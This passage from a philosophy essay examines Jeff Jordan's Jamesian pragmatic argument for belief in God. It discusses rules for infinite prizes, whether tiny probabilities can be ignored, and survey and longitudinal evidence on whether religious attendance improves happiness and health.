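where fa combines all the finite, earthly values in the table. In the example above, fa is −0.8, because earthly life favours belief. As H grows, fa/H approaches zero, and the only remaining question is whether pc is greater than ps. If pc is 0.00002 and ps is 0.00001, Duncan says, Christian belief has incomparably more expected utility. He aims the formula at the canonical wager and doesn't apply it to the Jamesian one. But the benefits on which Jordan relies are part of fa, so they disappear along with everything else in it.

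If God saves everyone, heaven adds the same amount to each row and makes no difference to the choice, so pG must be the probability of a God who saves *only* believers. An evidential tie about God in general doesn't settle that probability. Suppose an agnostic gives such a God a probability of 0.0002 and the sceptics' god 0.0003, divides the rest between naturalism and a God who saves everyone, and would be happier by 2 as a believer in both of those states. Salvation then contributes −100 to the case for belief, and this life contributes almost 2. Fanaticism therefore returns, this time in favour of unbelief. By this reasoning, the agnostic should give up a nearly certain benefit because the probabilities of two gods who almost certainly don't exist differ by one in ten thousand.

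Jordan can answer that the Next Best Thing rule is for people who have no probabilities for these gods, and so have nothing to put into the formula. But the two heavens cancel only if you judge the gods equally likely, which is different from having no idea which is more likely. If the difference between their probabilities could be anything from minus to plus one in a thousand, salvation could add or subtract as much as 1,000, and a benefit of 0.8 hardly matters. Similarly, if you can't decide whether to become a nurse or a carpenter, an extra $10 a year for carpenters won't settle it.

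That comparison may be unfair to Jordan. Suppose one of two sealed boxes contains a fortune, and you have no clue which. If one box has a $10 note taped to its lid, you should obviously take that one. The Jamesian wager is a good argument for anyone who similarly has no clue about the gods. But scripture and the sceptic's intellectual virtue are clues of a sort, and they point to different boxes. Someone who takes both seriously but can't weigh them against each other is more like the person choosing a career.

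### Jordan's rule for infinite prizes

On page 104 of his book, Jordan proposes that when every option has infinite expected utility, we should choose the one most likely to yield the infinite prize. Duncan illustrates this rule's appeal with two lottery tickets and an urn of a million marbles, one white and the rest black. SAFE BET pays out if a black marble is drawn, and LONG SHOT pays out if the white one is. If the prize is a million dollars, everyone should choose SAFE BET. If the prize is infinite happiness, the tickets have the same expected utility, but SAFE BET still seems clearly better. Jackson and Rogers (2019), in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, use a nearly identical pair of heavens to argue that rational people can prefer one infinite prospect to another.

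George Schlesinger had proposed much the same principle in 1994. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, agrees that the choice is obvious but says that the principle looks ad hoc unless it belongs to a systematic theory of preference. For finite prizes, the principle is the monotonicity axiom, which fails when prizes are infinite. Bartha's solution is to compare ratios of utilities, and Jackson and Rogers compare infinite rewards by their ratio in the limit. Jackson, in *Pragmatic Arguments for Theism*, says that repairs of this kind imply that, all else equal, people should wager on the religion they find most probable.

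The rule for infinite prizes helps Jordan against the coin-tosser and the hamburger-eater, but it also threatens to make the Jamesian wager redundant. In his 2008 table, every option offers a chance of an infinite prize. Anyone who thinks God more likely than the deviant deity should therefore believe in God, and anyone who thinks the reverse should not, without considering happiness in this life. Finite benefits could hardly take priority, since it would be foolish to give up SAFE BET for LONG SHOT just because LONG SHOT came with an extra $12. Jackson and Rogers likewise hold that finite consequences matter only when the infinite ones are balanced.

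Neither Duncan nor Jackson and Rogers bring this point against the Next Best Thing rule, and Jordan has a partial defence. The rule for infinite prizes needs a judgement about which prize is more likely, while the Next Best Thing rule is for people without probabilities, so the two never strictly conflict. But the first rule applies once someone finds one god slightly more credible than the other, even without assigning numbers, and most people who think about the question for long will probably form such an opinion. The Jamesian wager then applies only to people who can't rank the gods or who rank them exactly equal.

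### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Perhaps people should ignore very small probabilities. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested treating any probability below one in 10,000 as zero, because that was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, and such men don't worry about it. Bradley Monton defends a similar policy in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), with a much lower threshold of about one in two quadrillion.

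Monton's proposal is about decision theory in general, but it can be applied to Jordan's table. With a threshold as high as Buffon's, a person might ignore both the God who saves only believers and the god who saves only sceptics. The choice would then depend on which life is happier, and the Next Best Thing rule would not be needed. With Monton's threshold of one in two quadrillion, both gods would almost certainly stay in, since even a small fraction of 1 per cent is far larger than that. No threshold helps when each god has a probability of about 0.3, because the one in a million that reverses the verdict is the difference between two probabilities that are both too large to ignore.

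Ignoring small probabilities also has drawbacks, as Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024). A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with a slightly lower probability, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the reward by ten and the chance of getting it by 0.999, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has traded a guaranteed year for a less than one in a billion trillion chance of an enormously long life. To avoid this outcome, the person must at some point refuse a vastly better prize because of a trivial increase in risk, or else deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

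Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), argues that we should accept fanaticism because the alternatives are worse. If he is right, anyone who finds one of the two gods even slightly more likely should follow that opinion whatever research shows about happiness, which undermines Jordan's appeal to modest earthly benefits. If Monton is right and the threshold for ignoring small probabilities is high enough, happiness can decide the question, but an agnostic could then compare the lives of believers and unbelievers directly and leave the rival gods out of the decision table.

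## Does belief in God pay in this life?

Jordan's this-life premise is that believers fare better than unbelievers even if naturalism is true. Researchers can partly test this because he ties it to things they can measure. He adopts "something like Bentham's model of utility" (p. 90 of his book, quoted by Duncan), on which happiness depends on how long and how intense a person's pleasures are. He uses two measures, reported life satisfaction and life span. Belief passes his test if believers do better on average on at least one measure and worse on neither. He concludes that belief beats unbelief on happiness "at least slightly".

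Jordan's evidence includes the *Handbook of Religion and Health* (2001), in which Harold Koenig, Michael McCullough and David Larson reviewed earlier research. Of the studies on religion and happiness, 80 per cent found at least one significant positive correlation. People who attended services at least once a week had 25 to 33 per cent lower mortality over follow-up periods of 5 to 28 years.

The mortality figure is more impressive than the 80 per cent figure, which counts studies and doesn't measure how much happier religious people were. A study with ten measures of happiness would count as a success even if only one of them favoured the religious.

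### Correlation and cause

Richard Sloan argued in *Blind Faith* (2006) that many of these studies failed to account for other differences between religious people and everyone else. For example, churchgoers might live longer because they smoke less, or because people who are very ill can't get to church. Sloan also found signs that researchers had changed their hypotheses after seeing the results. A hypothesis chosen that way will fit the data even if the pattern arose by chance.

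Jordan discusses the problem of telling correlation from causation in a note to his reply to Schellenberg. Depressed people drink more than others, he writes, but the drinking might cause the depression, the depression might cause the drinking, or something else might cause both. He thinks the studies tend to support a causal role for religion. If the question remains open, he recommends acting as if religious commitment produces the benefits, since this does little harm and might do much good.

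That would be good advice about a cheap and harmless pill, but a religious life takes a good deal of time and money. If naturalism is true and belief doesn't make people happier, believers give up that time and money for nothing. F2, the value of believing in God under naturalism, could then be lower than F5, the value of believing in neither God nor a deviant deity.

### What recent studies found

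The Global Flourishing Study surveyed 202,898 people in 22 countries. VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Flourishing Study*, averaged the answers to twelve questions about happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security, each scored from 0 to 10. The averages rose with attendance at religious services:

| Attendance | Average score |
|---|---|
| Never | 6.86 |
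| A few times a year | 7.08 |
| One to three times a month | 7.21 |
| Once a week | 7.42 |
| More than once a week | 7.67 |

The difference between people who attend religious services most often and those who never attend is 0.81, more than the 0.69 between employees and people looking for work. The attendance difference varied widely by country, from 2.33 in Hong Kong to 0.15 in India, where it could be due to chance. Attenders also reported more physical pain.

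Some of the questions may favour religious people. One asks whether respondents understand their purpose in life, and many religions teach their members that they do. But the results for happiness and life satisfaction alone looked much the same.

These averages come from one round of interviews and don't adjust for other differences between the groups, so they can't show that attendance makes people flourish. VanderWeele and colleagues adjusted for family finances, abuse, health and several other factors when they looked at childhood, and found that adults who remembered attending weekly at age 12 scored 0.27 higher than those who had never attended. But this result relies on memory, and it concerns childhood attendance, which an agnostic adult can no longer choose. The study follows the same people from year to year, so its second and third waves, which Padgett, Cowden and colleagues describe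 in *Cohort update* (2026), could help show what happens to people who start attending as adults.

In *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* (2026), Bulbulia, Davis and colleagues in New Zealand followed 38,477 adults who were not attending religious services in 2018. They recorded attendance in 2019 and 2022, measured 24 aspects of well-being in 2023, and adjusted for 62 baseline characteristics, including earlier scores on all 24 outcomes.

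Only 2 or 3 per cent of non-attenders started attending monthly in any year, too few to estimate what would happen if everybody did. Bulbulia and colleagues instead estimated the effect of dividing each person's chance of staying away by five. For someone with a 97 per cent chance of staying away, that chance would fall to about 19 per cent, so they would probably attend.

Six outcomes improved reliably. The largest gains were in sexual satisfaction (0.086 of a standard deviation), meaning and purpose (0.085) and forgiveness (0.075), followed by a second measure of meaning, general health and satisfaction with one's body. A gain of 0.085 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Anxiety, depression, sleep and social support showed no reliable change.

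Life satisfaction, which Jordan uses to measure happiness, was one of the 24 outcomes. It had one of the strongest raw correlations with attendance but wasn't among the six outcomes that reliably improved. The test was strict, so it may have missed a small effect, and New Zealand is a secular country where attending church may benefit people less than it does elsewhere. The study also didn't measure life span. Still, an agnostic thinking of taking up religion has more in common with these New Zealanders, whose gains were small, than with lifelong churchgoers.

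### Going to church and believing in God

Most of this evidence is about attendance, while Jordan's premise is about belief, and people can believe without attending or attend without believing. Bulbulia and colleagues note that in earlier research attendance predicted health and well-being better than private devotion or self-rated religiosity did. *COPE*, a paper on linking mental health services with religious organisations, describes a review of the 276 most rigorous studies of health outcomes, selected from more than 6,000. The review's most consistent findings were also about communal religion, such as going to services.

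If attending religious services produces the benefits, an agnostic can get them by attending. Duncan knew of no studies designed to separate the effects of belief's comfort and confidence from those of healthy habits and supportive friends. To test Jordan's premise properly, researchers would need to compare believers and unbelievers in the same congregation.

Belief might still matter indirectly, by holding the congregation together. Duncan cites the anthropologist Richard Sosis, who studied two hundred communes founded in nineteenth-century America. After twenty years, 39 per cent of the religious communes survived, compared with 6 per cent of the secular ones. The religious communes that demanded the most sacrifices, such as giving up alcohol and tobacco, tended to last longest, but sacrifice made no difference to the survival of secular communes. Sosis explained that people don't ask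 whether a sacrifice is worthwhile when they consider it sacred.

This supports the idea that a religious community needs believers, but it doesn't follow that every member has to believe. The New Zealand study also somewhat supports Jordan, since an extra hour a week of ordinary socialising had no reliable effect on any outcome. Religious attendance may therefore offer more than company, though the added benefit could come from ritual or moral teaching as easily as from belief.

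### Other religions and other attitudes

Even if belief in God makes people happier than unbelief, other religions might make them just as happy. Schellenberg points out that the row in Jordan's table for belief in a deviant deity must cover every nontheistic religion, or the table leaves out real options. He finds no good reason to think that, under naturalism, believing in God (F2) has greater value than holding one of these other beliefs (F8).

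Jordan's sources are mostly about religion in general. In 2022 he was still quoting Rodney Stark and Roger Finke's claim, in the notes to his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, that religion improves health "regardless of the age, sex, race, ethnicity, nationality, or time period" studied. Schellenberg adds that the *Handbook*'s few studies of non-Western religions had similar results. He would expect this, because all religions offer hope of some ultimate good and a community that shares that hope.

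Jordan answered that a parent shouldn't pass over a tested therapy for an untested one. But if both therapies had the same active ingredient, the lack of trials would be a much weaker reason to expect less from the untested one. If hope and fellowship are what make religious people happier, a Buddhist meditation group may offer both. The Global Flourishing Study's averages can't settle this, because they combine attenders of all religions.

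The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes between strong support for theism, where theism alone provides a benefit, and weak support, where theism is one of several beliefs that do. It classes James's argument as weak support. That is enough for James, but under the Next Best Thing rule, a tie between religions would defeat the argument for believing in God in particular. Jordan replies, correctly, that a tie would not help the naturalist, but his conclusion would then be only that people should adopt some religion or other.

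Schellenberg's objection about F5 is more serious. He argues that faith without belief would bring the same benefits as belief. An average for everyone in the "believe in neither" row is a poor guide to how people with such faith fare, because it mixes them with convinced naturalists and people who merely hope that there is a God. He also thinks people deserve moral credit for choosing faith openly.

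The research on attendance gives his objection some support, though none of these studies measured faith without belief separately. Jordan warns that such people will probably end up believing, but this doesn't answer the objection, because they might come to believe and be no happier than before.

Schellenberg also complains that Jordan never assessed the benefits of naturalism. A person who thinks this world is all there is might enjoy it more fully, and might work harder for justice if nobody else is going to bring it about. Jordan answers that theism is more hopeful, since theists can expect justice to be done and human relationships to outlast death. These ideas do seem hopeful, but research is needed to show whether holding them makes people happier. In New Zealand, starting to attend religious services had no reliable effect on anxiety or depression.

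### Happiness that rests on a mistake

Duncan argues that even if believers were clearly happier, their happiness may be worth less if naturalism is true, because part of it would come from a false belief. In an example he borrows from Thomas Nagel, a man is happy because of his friends, who ridicule him behind his back. The man never finds out, so he feels no worse than someone with real friends. Most of us would still think his life was going less well.

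Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives people a lifetime of pleasant illusions, is a similar case. Jordan could object that nobody should *knowingly* choose an illusion, whereas his wagerer doesn't know that God doesn't exist. But Nagel's man doesn't know the truth either, and the column of the table in which God doesn't exist decides the Jamesian wager.

Duncan calls the loss of value a "fantasy discount". Let H be the part of a believer's happiness that comes from religious belief, x the rest, and d the fraction of H's value that is lost if the belief is false. Under naturalism, the believer's happiness is worth:

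x + (1 − d)·H

In the earlier example, life under naturalism is worth 12 to a believer and 10 to a nonbeliever. If 6 of the believer's 12 units come from religion, the believer's total becomes 6 + (1 − d)·6, or 12 − 6d. When d is greater than 1/3, this total is below 10 and Jordan's argument favours unbelief.

Duncan also considers a version of the wager that ignores the afterlife and gives God and naturalism equal odds. The discount then applies only half the time, so the believer's expected total is 12 − 3d, and belief loses once d is greater than 2/3. Both limits depend on how far ahead the believer starts, which matters because Jordan claims only a slight advantage. If the believer began with 10.5 units, 6 of them from religion, a discount of just over 1/12 would defeat Jordan's version.

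Someone who thinks that only feelings count, as Bentham did, will set d at zero. Duncan's examples are reasons to doubt that view, but they don't determine how large d should be. The philosopher L. W. Sumner, who holds that well-being consists in authentic happiness, would let people decide how much to discount a past happiness that turned out to be based on a mistake.

A theist might reply that unbelievers should face the same discount if God exists. Duncan thinks this would rarely matter, because most atheists get little of their happiness from atheism, just as few people are cheered by the thought that there are no leprechauns. Agnostics don't have a false belief whether or not God exists.

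A better reply is that many of the benefits of religion are real even if God does not exist. If churchgoing adds five years to your life, you can spend them with your grandchildren, and a friend you met at church is still a friend. Duncan sees no reason to discount happiness that depends only indirectly on a false belief. In the New Zealand results, better health and a better sex life would keep their full value. There would be more reason to discount the gain in meaning and purpose if it came from thinking that God has a plan for you.

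This reply creates another difficulty for Jordan. The benefits that lose the least value under the discount, such as health and friendship, are also the easiest to get without believing. Comfort at the thought of heaven does require belief, or something close to it, but under naturalism it is the clearest case of happiness based on a mistake. To defend the this-life premise, Jordan needs benefits that depend on belief but keep most of their value if the belief is false. The cohesion of the religious communes Sosis studied may be an example.

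### Harms and dogmatism

Religion can also make people unhappy, for instance through guilt, fear of hell or shame about sex. It may also harm others, and Jordan cannot dismiss that harm as irrelevant to a self-interested bet. He claims that belief is rational *all things considered*, and Duncan notes that this includes moral reasons.

Religion also has social benefits to weigh against these harms. In the Global Flourishing Study, people who attended services more often were more likely to report volunteering, giving to charity and helping strangers. But Duncan cites a 2008 review by Ara Norenzayan and Azim Shariff, who found that religious people's generosity was most evident when their reputation within their own group was at stake. Neither finding shows whether religion does more good than harm overall.

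Duncan suggests that Jordan recommend only *non-dogmatic* belief, since dogmatic and exclusive kinds of religion probably do most of the damage. One worry is that moderate believers help dogmatists flourish by making it respectable to believe without sufficient evidence. Duncan thinks this worry has a good answer, since we don't usually blame moderate drinkers for alcoholism.

He is more troubled by the possibility that dogmatism also produces many of the benefits. A person who never doubts may get more comfort from religion than one who often does. Duncan cites research by Daniel Batson, Patricia Schoenrade and Larry Ventis (1993), who distinguished between people who value having religious answers and those who value searching for them. Valuing answers was associated with less illness and worry. Valuing the search was not, though it was associated with open-mindedness.

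These are correlations too, and a searcher is only roughly the same as a non-dogmatic believer. Still, they count against Jordan's argument. His wagerers know that the evidence is balanced and are supposed to keep this in mind after they come to believe, so they would probably have more in common with the searchers.

### Which religion?

Jordan defines God without reference to any church or scripture, but hardly anybody in these studies attended services devoted to such a God. This supports Duncan's point that the wager may need an evidential tie over the truth of a particular religion, such as Christianity, as well as over God's existence.

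It is difficult for the evidence to be evenly balanced both on whether God exists and on whether Christianity is true. Christianity can be true only if God exists, so its probability is the probability that God exists multiplied by the probability that Christianity is true given that God exists. An agnostic who gives God's existence a probability of one half can therefore give Christianity one half only if they are certain that Christianity is true if God exists. If they think that conditional probability is also one half, Christianity's probability is one quarter, and under Jordan's defeasible evidentialism they normally should not believe it.

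Jordan could advise such a person to believe only that God exists and to join a congregation that asks for nothing more. Such congregations exist, and this advice would be consistent with the wager's own rules. But if congregations resemble Sosis's communes, those that ask the least of their members may also be the least likely to last.
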